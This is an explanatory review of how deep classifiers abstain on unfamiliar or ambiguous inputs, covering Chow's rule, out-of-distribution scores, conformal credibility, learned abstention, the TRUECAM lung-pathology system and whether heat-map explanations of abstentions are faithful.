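# How deep classifiers abstain on unfamiliar inputs, and whether the reasons they give are reliable

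## What it means for a classifier to abstain and to say why

A classifier is a program that gives each input a label from a fixed set, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a skin lesion. A deep classifier does this with a neural network of many layers, trained on correctly labelled examples. By default, it labels every input, even a photograph too blurred to judge or one unlike anything in the training data. A reject option is a rule that lets the classifier give no label, which is called abstaining or rejecting the input. Developers can add this rule to a finished classifier or have the classifier learn it during training. In medicine, a rejected case would typically go to a human expert.

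In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace the idea of abstention to papers that C. K. Chow and others published around 1970. Work on explaining abstentions is much more recent. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues wrote in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (2022) that nobody had considered such explanations yet, but Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues had already published heat maps of what drove a network to abstain in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019).

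A classifier that learned to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on photographs without pen marks may later receive a photograph with ink next to the lesion. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) catalogues such marks in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images, where they appear in black, purple, green, red or blue, on the skin, on hair or on the lesion itself. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 25,266 skin images free of ink, rulers and colour charts, then tested how well various methods could pick out 2,358 images with ink. Researchers call inputs that resemble the training data in-distribution, and those that don't out-of-distribution (OOD).

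### Coverage, accuracy and Chow's rule

Two numbers describe how well a classifier with a reject option performs: its coverage, which is the share of inputs it answers, and its accuracy on those inputs. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) represents the system as a predictor f, which picks a label, and a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it abstains. Usually g compares a score computed for each input with a threshold. Coverage over N inputs is the sum of g(x) divided by N. Selective risk, the error rate on answered inputs, is the number of errors on those inputs divided by the sum of g(x).

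Fernandes and Rocha (2026) illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and coverage in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*. They fitted a simple linear classifier to measurements of breast tumours and tested it on 171 cases. Without a reject option, it got 93.57% right, making 11 errors. With one, it abstained on 34 cases and got 98.54% of the other 137 right, making 2 errors. Abstaining avoided 9 errors but also withheld 25 correct answers. On a set of sonar readings, the same procedure raised accuracy from 68.25% to 94.44%, but only by abstaining on 71.43% of the inputs. Accuracy on answered inputs means little without coverage, because a system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases.

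How readily a system should abstain depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label has a loss of 0 and an abstention has a loss of 0.2. If the most probable class has probability p, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. This exceeds the loss from abstaining when p is below 0.8, so the system should then abstain. For example, it should refer a lesion that is benign with probability 0.7 to a doctor, because answering would have an expected loss of 0.3. If the probability is 0.9, the expected loss falls to 0.1 and the system should label the lesion benign. This follows Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the top probability is below 1 − α, where α is the loss from abstaining. With two classes, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so a system will never abstain if α is 0.5 or more.

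As Hendrickx and colleagues point out, the rule assumes that the probabilities are the true ones. A network's probabilities are estimates and can be badly wrong. Thulasidasan and colleagues gave every monkey picture in a training set a random label and trained an ordinary network on that set. On new monkey pictures, the network still made many predictions with a probability of 0.9 or more, most of them wrong, and a rule with a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted them all.

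Unfamiliar inputs cause a different problem, because an ordinary classifier estimates how probable each class is given the photograph, but not how unusual the photograph is. It may well give "malignant" a probability of 0.95 for a lesion with ink beside it, in which case it does not abstain under Chow's rule.

### What makes an answer unreliable

Much of the literature divides the grounds for abstaining into two kinds. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), for example, distinguishes novelty rejection, when an input falls where there was little or no training data, from ambiguity rejection, when it falls where the label itself is ambiguous. The inked photograph is a case of novelty, as are pictures from a broken camera and pictures of something that isn't skin.

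Ambiguity has more varied causes. A lesion may have the outline of a melanoma and the even colour of a harmless mole, and so fit both classes. The photograph may also lack information needed to tell them apart, such as whether the lesion has grown since last year; Hendrickx and colleagues count missing features among the sources of ambiguity. The training labels may conflict because doctors labelled similar-looking lesions differently. Hendrickx and colleagues also include a cause that has little to do with the input, which is that the model is too simple, for instance because it can only draw a straight boundary between classes whose real boundary is curved.

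Knowing which of these causes is the right one is useful in practice because each needs a different remedy. Adding inked photographs to the training set should help when the cause is ink. When two classes overlap in photographs, more photographs of the same kind will not separate them, but a biopsy or an older picture might.

Statisticians make a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and can't be removed by more data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced by more knowledge. Tossing a coin of unknown bias many times reduces the epistemic uncertainty about its bias, but the result of the next toss is still a matter of chance, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues connect novelty rejection with epistemic uncertainty from a lack of data, and ambiguity rejection with either aleatoric uncertainty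 or epistemic uncertainty from a model of the wrong form. This correspondence is weakest for missing information. Uncertainty about whether a lesion has grown is aleatoric for a classifier that sees only one photograph, but epistemic for a clinic that can look up last year's photograph.

An input can also give a classifier several reasons to abstain. The lesion beside the ink, for example, may itself be a borderline case. If a system abstains whenever a novelty check or an ambiguity check fires but logs only the abstention, nobody can tell afterwards which check caused it. Hendrickx and colleagues note that identifying the true type of abstention takes extra design, such as a carefully chosen order of checks.

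To catch unfamiliar inputs, developers use a detector, the part of the system that scores an input as in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it ranks a random in-distribution input above a random OOD one. If a clean photograph gets a higher familiarity score than an inked one in nine out of ten random pairs, the AUROC is 0.9. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

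The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images. Anthony and colleagues report that its AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Neither colour of ink appeared in the training images, so a detector's score is at best a rough guide to what was new. AUROC also combines results across all possible thresholds. A clinic cannot tell from a good AUROC how many inked photographs its own threshold will stop, or why a particular photograph scored low.

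### Three questions in one "why"

A doctor who asks why the system abstained on the inked photograph could be asking any of three questions. The first is which rule fired, for example because the top class probability was below 0.8 or the familiarity score was below its cut-off. The second is what in the photograph made the rule fire, such as the ink, the lighting or the border of the lesion. The third is whether the photograph really was unfamiliar, which depends on what the training set contained and cannot be determined from the detector's score.

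An explanation can correctly identify something new in the input but be wrong about why the system abstained. Suppose the familiarity score falls below its threshold, and the system displays the message "unfamiliar ink mark" with the ink highlighted. An engineer then erases the ink digitally, but the score hardly changes because dim lighting had lowered it. The message was right about which rule fired and that the ink was new, but wrong about what made the rule fire. Now suppose instead that the input passed the familiarity check, and the system abstained because "benign" and "malignant" scored 0.6 and 0.4. The ink is still new, but the same message now names the wrong rule.

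People can also wrongly attribute an abstention to unfamiliarity. Thulasidasan and colleagues put a smudge on 10% of their training images and gave those images random labels, then trained a network that could abstain during training. On new images, the network abstained on most of the smudged ones and very few others. In a heat map of the features behind one such abstention, the smudge dominated, and the network classified the same picture correctly without it. This is good evidence that the network abstained because of the smudge. But it would be false to say that it abstained because the smudge was unfamiliar, since the network had seen smudges in training and learned that they go with unreliable labels.

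Researchers can easily establish that an inked image is unfamiliar to a classifier if they removed every inked image from its training set. Outside the laboratory, someone has to search the training data and then decide how large a difference makes an input unfamiliar. For this reason, Anthony and colleagues define out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs case by case. They argue that a boundary fixed in advance would presuppose a perfect detector.

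An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually caused the decision, and plausible if it looks right to people. A map that highlights the ink in the dimly lit photograph is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlighted an empty, underexposed corner might be faithful, but most dermatologists would find it absurd. Erasing the ink and computing the score again is a simple test of faithfulness, whereas judging the map by eye tests only plausibility. Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not show that the input was unfamiliar, because the classifier may have flagged a familiar input by mistake.

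### Does an added threshold have reasons?

What we can say about an abstention may depend on how the developers built the reject option. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, a philosophical study, Schuster (2024) distinguishes attached from merged abstention. In the attached systems that matter most for the argument, a finished classifier first picks a class, such as "benign". A separate component then compares the certainty of that answer with a threshold and either passes the answer on or withholds it.

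In merged systems, the network learns abstention as one of its outputs. Developers can label some training images "abstain" by hand. Alternatively, they can leave the labels alone and change the loss, the penalty that training minimises, to 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and some α in between for an abstention. The network then learns to abstain on the kinds of image where the chance of a wrong answer is greater than α.

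Schuster reasons that an explanation of a single decision should point back to features of the input. In an attached system, the network learns to connect features with "benign" and "malignant" but not with abstention, because a programmer adds the threshold afterwards. The only direct reason for abstaining on a particular photograph is therefore that the certainty was below the threshold. A merged system also learns to connect features with abstention, so any method that finds the features behind "malignant" can also find those behind "abstain".

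Schuster restricts the claim to ambiguous inputs and to thresholds applied after the prediction, and allows for indirect explanations. For example, if a dog's head is evidence for "husky" and its tail is evidence for "retriever", a person can infer why the certainty was low.

Evidence from merged systems supports the argument. In addition to their experiment with smudges, Thulasidasan and colleagues trained their abstaining network on the monkey pictures with random labels. It abstained on about 80% of new monkey pictures, even though no training image was labeled "abstain". In the heat map they show, the monkey's own features led to the abstention.

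An attached rule takes an input and returns "answer" or "abstain", which makes it a classifier with two classes, and methods that explain classifiers apply to it. The claim that attached systems have only one direct reason to give is therefore harder to defend. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, apply such a method to a system that rejects an input x when r(x) < θ, where r measures certainty and θ is the threshold. They generate many slight variations of a rejected input, record which of them the system also rejects, and fit a small decision tree to the results. The tree shows which features matter for the rejection and yields a counterfactual, an altered version of the input on which the decision would have been different.

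Artelt and colleagues got modest results when they added noise to 30% of the features in four tables of mostly medical measurements and explained only the rejections that the noise had caused. Depending on the data and the classifier, the trees' feature rankings recovered between 18% and 58% of the noisy features on average, and the counterfactuals between 4% and 50%. Some misses may be harmless, since a few noisy features could have been enough to cause a rejection. Still, the tables were small and the classifiers simple, and an explanation that omits half of the noisy features gives a doctor weak guidance.

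Fernandes and Rocha, who also set their thresholds after training, provide a cleaner counterexample. Their classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and abstains when the sum lies between a lower and an upper threshold. For each abstention, they compute the smallest set of features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. For example, a toy classifier might use three lesion measurements a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and abstain when the score 4a + b − c − 2 is between −1.2 and 1.2. It abstains on a lesion with a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and c = 0.3, which scores 0.6. With a fixed at 0.5, the score reduces to b − c, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the value of a alone guarantees the abstention. Neither b nor c alone would guarantee it.

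That reason refers directly to the input and is faithful by construction. The method took about a sixth of a second per abstention on 784-pixel images. But it works only for linear models, and Fernandes and Rocha describe exact explanations of this type as impractical for large deep networks.

Both methods do reconstruct a reason from outside, and the threshold itself has still learned nothing, as a defender of Schuster could reply. But the heat maps for merged systems also come from a separate method applied to the network, and how much a feature contributed to a decision depends on what the system computes, not on how it came to compute it. A weaker form of the argument holds, because standard tools apply directly to the abstain output of a merged system, while an attached system needs an extra step.

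Merging the reject option with the classifier also makes it harder to see why the model abstained. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, the effects of predicting and rejecting can't be told apart in an integrated model, whereas a separate filter makes it clear why a prediction was or was not made. Anyone who mainly wants to know which rule fired has reason to prefer the separate filter.

Finally, the argument does not cover unfamiliar inputs. Schuster calls explaining them "rather trivial", because one can always point to the distance between the input and the training data. But for the inked photograph, that explanation does not identify whether the ink, the lighting or the lesion caused the distance. Merged training does not solve this by itself, because a network can learn to associate abstention only with features that occur in its training images, and none of those images contained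 the ink.

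## How the decision to abstain is computed

What a doctor can learn from an abstention depends on how the system computes the score it compares with its threshold. A deep classifier turns a photograph into a list of internal features, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its last layer uses the features to compute one output per class, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts detectors into output-based methods, which use the logits or probabilities, and feature-based methods, which use the features. Most of the reject options that Hasan and colleagues reviewed take their score from an already trained network.

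### Scores from the class outputs

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For logits z₁, …, z_K, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest probability the network assigns to any class. A system that abstains when this score is below a threshold applies Chow's rule, with the network's estimates in place of the true probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested how well the score detects unfamiliar inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the score ranked CIFAR-10 photographs above pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. For a network trained on handwritten digits, it ranked digits above random noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

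The digit classifier nevertheless gave the noise images an average top probability of 0.91. Ranking images by top probability worked because real digits scored even higher. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would have done much worse. More than half of the noise images must have scored above it to produce that average, and they would have been labelled as digits.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the score separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.93. A developer can therefore use the score to catch both errors and unfamiliar inputs, but a low score doesn't show which of the two occurred. It supports only "no class stands out" as the reason for abstaining.

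Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (2, 1, 0.1) for one photograph and (9, 8, 7.1) for another. The exponentials of the first set are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The second set gives the same probabilities, because adding 7 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when each exponential is divided by their sum.

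Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)),

where T is a constant that is 1 in the simplest case. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score and rejects inputs that score at or below a threshold. For the two photographs, the scores are log 11.21 = 2.42 and 2.42 + 7 = 9.42.

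| Logits | Top probability | Energy score | Softmax threshold of 0.7 | Energy threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0.1) | 0.66 | 2.42 | abstain | abstain |
| (9, 8, 7.1) | 0.66 | 9.42 | abstain | answer |

No class stands out in either photograph, but only the first has little evidence for any class. An energy threshold supports giving this lack of evidence as the reason for abstaining. If the second photograph shows a lesion with strong signs of two diseases, a message about missing evidence would mislead the doctor.

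In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had nearly the same top softmax probability (1.0 and 0.99), but their energy scores differed more (11.19 and 7.11). They compared the two scores on six sets of unfamiliar images, setting each score's threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed. On average, 51% of the unfamiliar images also passed with softmax and 33% with energy. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 with softmax to 0.919 with energy, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number sets.

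The energy score is an imperfect measure of evidence. Liu and colleagues argue that it tracks how common an input is, because training pushes down the energy of the training images. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when every logit rises by the same amount. The loss therefore doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, which affects the energy score but not the softmax probabilities. *TriScore* (2026) adds that some classes have high logits in general, even for inputs that give no stronger evidence for them, which also distorts the score. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

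Developers can also train a network directly to assign different energies to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their network on a large set of unrelated web images, penalizing it whenever one of these had low energy or a CIFAR-10 image had high energy. The share of unfamiliar images that the network accepted fell to 3.3%. After such training, the network may abstain partly for another reason, which is that the input resembles the web images.

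### High confidence far from the training data

A very common type of network becomes more confident in its predictions as inputs become less like anything it has seen. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies this type, which is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

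Suppose an input x, which is a list of numbers, is multiplied by an ever larger factor t. Because the network has finitely many linear regions, tx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as t grows. Unless two classes have the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and the top probability approaches 1. With two classes whose logits are 2t and t, for example, the top probability is 0.73 at t = 1, 0.993 at t = 5 and 0.99995 at t = 10. This argument doesn't depend on the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that the top probability approaches 1 for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical linear functions in any region.

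Neither thresholding the top probability nor rescaling the logits by a constant before the softmax can detect these inputs. The energy score also fails in this example because it is always at least as large as the top logit, which keeps growing. Radial basis function networks, an older design that computes its outputs from an input's closeness to the training points, avoid this problem because they assign about equal probability to every class far from the data.

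Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph can't be scaled up forever, as the theorem requires. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict the network's confidence on the skin lesion with ink beside it, and a developer has to measure it. Hein and colleagues also found that networks can be highly confident on images that look like noise, even within the normal pixel range. To reduce this, they made half of each training batch noise images, searched near each one for the version on which the network was most confident, and penalised that confidence. This also lowered confidence on unrelated sets of real images.

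### Distance from the training data

Feature-based scores ask how far an input lies from the training images. For the Mahalanobis score, developers run the training images through the finished network and record the mean feature list μ_c of each class c, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary and correlate within classes. For a new input with features h(x), the squared distance to class c is

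D_c(x)² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The system abstains if the distance to even the nearest class is above a threshold.

The matrix expresses the distance in units of normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A photograph that differs from the class mean by 3 on the first feature is one standard deviation away. One that differs by 1.5 on the second is three standard deviations away, so it scores as more unusual even though the raw difference is half as large. This score also flags the scaled-up inputs on which softmax fails. The logits are linear functions of the features, so they can grow without limit only if the features do, and then the distance grows as well.

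*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that the Mahalanobis score assumes the features form a mixture of Gaussian distributions, in practice one rounded cloud per class. Real classes may not fit this assumption. Suppose that benign moles on pale skin cluster around −2 on some feature, and benign moles on dark skin around 2. An unfamiliar image at 0, the class mean, would get a perfect score even though no training image is near it.

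A nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption. The system stores the features of the training images, usually rescaled to a common length, and finds the k closest to the new input. The score is the distance to the k-th closest:

r_k(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x₍k₎)‖,

where x₍k₎ is that training image. The system abstains if r_k(x) is above a threshold. In the example with the moles, the strange image is about 2 away from its nearest neighbours, far more than a typical mole. The system can also show a doctor which training images came closest, as can Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method that uses the neighbours to judge the label as well.

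Both distances support the reason "the features of this input are far from those of the training images". They come closer than any other score to measuring whether an input is unfamiliar, but they compare only features that the network learned in order to separate benign from malignant. If it learned to ignore everything outside the lesion, ink on the surrounding skin may barely change the features, and the inked photograph will be scored as familiar. In the extreme case, which researchers call feature collapse, very different images have nearly the same features.

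### Conformal credibility

An energy score of 5 may be high for one network and low for another. Conformal prediction replaces such raw numbers with a rank among labelled examples that the developers kept out of training, the calibration set. It starts with a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits an input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, use a common choice:

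s(x, k) = 1 − p_k(x),

where p_k(x) is the network's probability for label k. The developers compute this score for each of the R calibration examples with its correct label. For a new input, the system then gives each possible label k a p-value:

(1 + the number of calibration scores that are at least s(x, k)) / (R + 1).

An input's credibility is the highest p-value of any label, and the system can abstain when credibility is low. It can instead list every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen error level ε. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, this list contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. A system that must give a single answer abstains unless the list has exactly one label.

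Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and a new lesion is benign with probability 0.6. The nonconformity scores are 0.4 for "benign" and 0.6 for "malignant". If 7 calibration examples scored at least 0.4 and 3 of them at least 0.6, the p-values are 0.08 and 0.04, and the credibility is the larger of these, 0.08. The system lists the labels whose p-values exceed the error level ε. With ε = 0.05, the list contains only "benign" and the system answers. With ε = 0.03, it contains both labels, which suggests that the system cannot distinguish them. With ε = 0.1, it is empty, which suggests that neither label fits. The photograph and the network are the same in all three cases, so the difference between "both fit" and "neither fits" comes entirely from the error level that the developers chose.

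Low credibility supports the explanation that even the best label fits the input worse than the correct label fits most calibration examples. The nonconformity score determines what "fits" means. When that score is 1 − p_k(x), the best label is the most probable one, so credibility ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum softmax probability, apart from ties. A lesion that the network wrongly classifies as malignant with probability 0.95 because of the ink will therefore tend to have high credibility. To make credibility sensitive to distance from the training data, developers would have to include that distance in the nonconformity score.

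### Learning when to abstain

Developers can instead have the network learn when to abstain. The deep abstaining classifier of Thulasidasan and colleagues, the network that learned to abstain on smudges and monkeys, has one output more than there are classes. The softmax covers all the outputs, and the extra one gives the probability of abstaining. Call this a, and let q be the probability of the correct label once abstention has been left out, that is, the label's probability divided by 1 − a. The loss on one training image is

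(1 − a) · (−log q) + α · log(1 / (1 − a)).

The first term is the ordinary penalty for a poor prediction, which shrinks as the network abstains more. The second is a penalty for abstaining, scaled by α. With α = 1 and an image whose correct label gets a probability q of only 0.1, the loss is 2.30 if the network does not abstain (a = 0) and 1.84 if a is 0.5, so training pushes the network towards abstention. If q is 0.9, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.75 as a goes from 0 to 0.5, so training pushes it away from abstention.

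Starting from no abstention, abstaining a little lowers the loss when −log q is greater than α. For α = 1, this happens when q is below 0.37. Raising α to 2 lowers the cut-off to 0.14, so the network answers more inputs but makes more mistakes. Lowering α to 0.5 raises the cut-off to 0.61 and has the opposite effect.

Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that if α stays constant, a network that trains for long enough ends up abstaining on everything or on nothing. If α is very small, the penalty for abstaining is almost zero and the network stops learning. With a larger α, the network gradually memorises even the random labels, q rises, and abstaining no longer lowers the loss. They therefore train without abstention for 20 passes through the data, then start α well below the level at which abstaining stops lowering the loss and raise it steadily. In the smudge experiment, the network first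 abstained on all but the easiest images. Between passes 120 and 150 its abstention rate settled at about 10%, the share of images with smudges, and later it began to memorise. Developers have to use separate validation images to decide when to stop training.

*Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems* (Barnes and Barnes, 2021) made the trade-off easier to set. It used a slightly different loss and a controller that adjusts α during training until the network abstains on a chosen share of inputs. In tests on simulated maps of sea temperature, with shares from 5% to 95%, accuracy rose as coverage fell, both for this network and for an ordinary one that withheld its least probable answers. The abstaining network was more accurate at most levels of coverage, but by at most 4.5 percentage points.

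When such a network abstains on an input, this supports the explanation that inputs sharing some of its features were hard to label correctly in training. Identifying those features requires another method, such as a heat map. The loss contains no term for how unusual an input is, so the abstention gives no basis for saying that the input is unlike the training data.

### How well detectors work now

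Researchers usually test detectors by training a network on one set of images and adding images from another at test time. A simple alternative, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), is to leave one or more classes out of training and use them as the unfamiliar inputs. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, separates near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) images, which resemble the training set, from far-OOD images, which differ more. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) lists OpenOOD's pairings, in which CIFAR-10 is near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

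The table gives AUROCs for these two pairings. The softmax and Mahalanobis results come from *RankOOD* (2025). The last row comes from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses CLIP, a large network trained on captioned images.

| Detector, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set | Against CIFAR-10 (near) | Against handwritten digits (far) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.785 | 0.761 |
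| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.559 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers combined | 0.439 | 0.982 |
| Detector based on CLIP | 0.842 | 0.9997 |

Detecting digits as unfamiliar is now almost solved, but near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, remain difficult. Mahalanobis scores do badly on these images, although they sound the most like a measure of unfamiliarity. The version that combines several layers is nearly perfect on digits but worse than chance on CIFAR-10, whose images it tends to rank as more familiar than the kind the network was trained on. Testing a detector on only one type of unfamiliar image is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

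A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and still accept many unfamiliar images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* tested its CLIP detector with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar set. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.842 on NINCO, which contains images of objects outside those classes, but a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 61% of NINCO images. On close-up pictures of textures, the AUROC was 0.967 and 18% were accepted. *AOE* (2026) reports that ordinary softmax also accepts many near-OOD images on sets of smaller pictures, with 48% passing when the familiar set is CIFAR-10 and 55% when it is CIFAR-100.

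The success of CLIP also changes what "unfamiliar" means. Its training data, hundreds of millions of images from the web, probably included many of the objects in NINCO, even though they are outside the list of labels. If so, "This is none of the classes I was asked about" would be an accurate reason to abstain, but "I have never seen anything like this" would be false.

### TRUECAM, a system for cancer pathology

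Zhang and colleagues combined several of these rules in TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in images of tissue slides. A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so the system cuts it into tiles and discards those with little diagnostic value, such as normal or dead tissue. It rejects slides that seem to be outside its scope. For each remaining slide, it makes a conformal list of labels and abstains if the list contains both cancers.

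In tests with ε = 0.05, a standard image network misclassified 14 of 89 patients. With TRUECAM added, the same network misclassified fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15. To test the scope check, Zhang and colleagues added slides of normal tissue taken from near tumours, which look much like the cancer slides but belong to neither class. The check reached an AUROC of 0.960. When set to catch 98% of the normal slides, it also rejected 13.1% of the valid ones.

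The conformal guarantee depends on this check. When half of the slides were normal tissue and the system did not screen them out, the list contained the correct label in only 47.7% of cases, against a target of 95%. This is close to the expected 47.5%, because a list of cancers cannot contain the correct label for healthy tissue, and 95% of the remaining half is 47.5% of the total. With the check, the figure rose to 93.1%.

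Zhang and colleagues compared two scores for the scope check. One is 1 minus the top class probability, averaged over the tiles. The other is the uncertainty from a Gaussian process used as the last layer, which grows with distance from the training data. To prevent feature collapse, they also constrained the earlier layers to keep the features of different images distinct. For the standard network, the probability score did better, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.910. The Gaussian process score did better for two large networks already trained on many kinds of tissue, with 0.983 against 0.967 for UNI and 0.993 against 0.854 for CONCH. An earlier version of the paper, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), suggests that distances become more informative when the features are richer.

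The version with UNI or CONCH shows the message "outside the system's scope" when a slide is far from the training slides. The version with the standard network shows it when the class probabilities are low, so a pathologist could also see it for a slide of a genuine but ambiguous lung cancer.

Whether TRUECAM abstains on a slide can also depend on the other slides a hospital sends. The system makes its lists longer when out-of-scope slides are more common, to compensate for those it fails to detect. It may therefore answer on a slide in one hospital and abstain on the same slide in another.

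Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on stored slides and did not study how pathologists would handle the abstentions. They also applied the scope check to slides from a second collection, on which the standard network had been less accurate. Accuracy rose when the slides with the most suspicious scores were excluded, but it remains unclear what made the second collection different.

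## Highlighting the parts of the input behind an abstention

A doctor who learns that the system abstained on the inked photograph may want a heat map showing whether the ink was responsible. Such a map is a feature attribution, which weights each part of the input by its influence on an output. Researchers designed most attribution methods to explain labels, and *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls research on explanations for abstaining classifiers limited. Two common methods, LIME and gradient-times-input, also work for abstentions, but the meaning of their weights depends on which output they explain.

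### How LIME and gradient-times-input assign weights

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, only requires running the system on new inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide a photograph into patches of similar pixels and make many copies in which randomly chosen patches are grey. They run the system on every copy and fit a simple weighted sum to its outputs. For text, they remove words instead of greying out patches. The fit minimises

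Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the system's output for copy z, g(z) is the estimate from the weighted sum, and π(z) makes copies close to the original count more. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a network with an abstain output gives these probabilities of abstaining:

| Visible patches | Probability of abstaining |
|---|---|
| Ink and lesion | 0.8 |
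| Lesion only | 0.3 |
| Ink only | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

The sum 0.2 + 0.5 · ink + 0.1 · lesion fits all four rows, where "ink" and "lesion" are 1 when visible and 0 when not. LIME would therefore give the ink a weight of 0.5 and the lesion 0.1. A weighted sum seldom fits a real network this well. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggest reporting how well the sum fits.

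A simple model can also reproduce the decision and still miss most of its causes. In the worst of the tests by Artelt and colleagues described earlier, the decision tree found only 18% of the noisy measurements, even though it matched the system's decision on every rejected tumour record.

Gradient-times-input is much faster but needs access to the inside of the network. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the weight of input feature xᵢ for output S as

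Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the output changes with the feature. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital from two investments as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10. If someone puts 10,000 into the first investment and 100 into the second, the weights are 10,500 and 1,000, so the first contributes more to the total even though the second has the better return.

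For a linear model like this one, the weights are exact contributions. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) points out that gradient-times-input treats a deep network roughly as if it were linear. This approximation fails when an output has levelled off. Suppose an abstain score is S = min(x, 1), where x is the amount of ink. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, so the ink gets no weight, although removing all of it would lower the score from 1 to 0. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and measures the change in the output, would give the ink a weight of 1.

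### Which output the weights explain

Gradient methods and LIME can both be applied directly to a learned abstain output. When abstention instead comes from a threshold added after training, researchers have to choose whether to explain the decision or the score behind it. The decision changes only at the threshold, so its gradient is zero for almost every input. Gradient methods therefore have to explain the score, while LIME can explain either.

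Different scores produce different maps. Suppose the photograph has a logit z₁ for "malignant" and z₂ for "benign", and that "malignant" is the more probable class, with probability p. The gradient of the top probability is

p(1 − p) · (∂z₁/∂xᵢ − ∂z₂/∂xᵢ),

whereas the gradient of the energy score from the previous section, with T = 1, is

p · ∂z₁/∂xᵢ + (1 − p) · ∂z₂/∂xᵢ.

If more ink raises both logits at the same rate, the ink gets zero weight in a map of the top probability but may get a large weight in a map of the energy score. If p is 0.95, the energy map is almost the same as the map for the "malignant" logit, so a developer using it to find what made the photograph look familiar would mostly see what made it look malignant.

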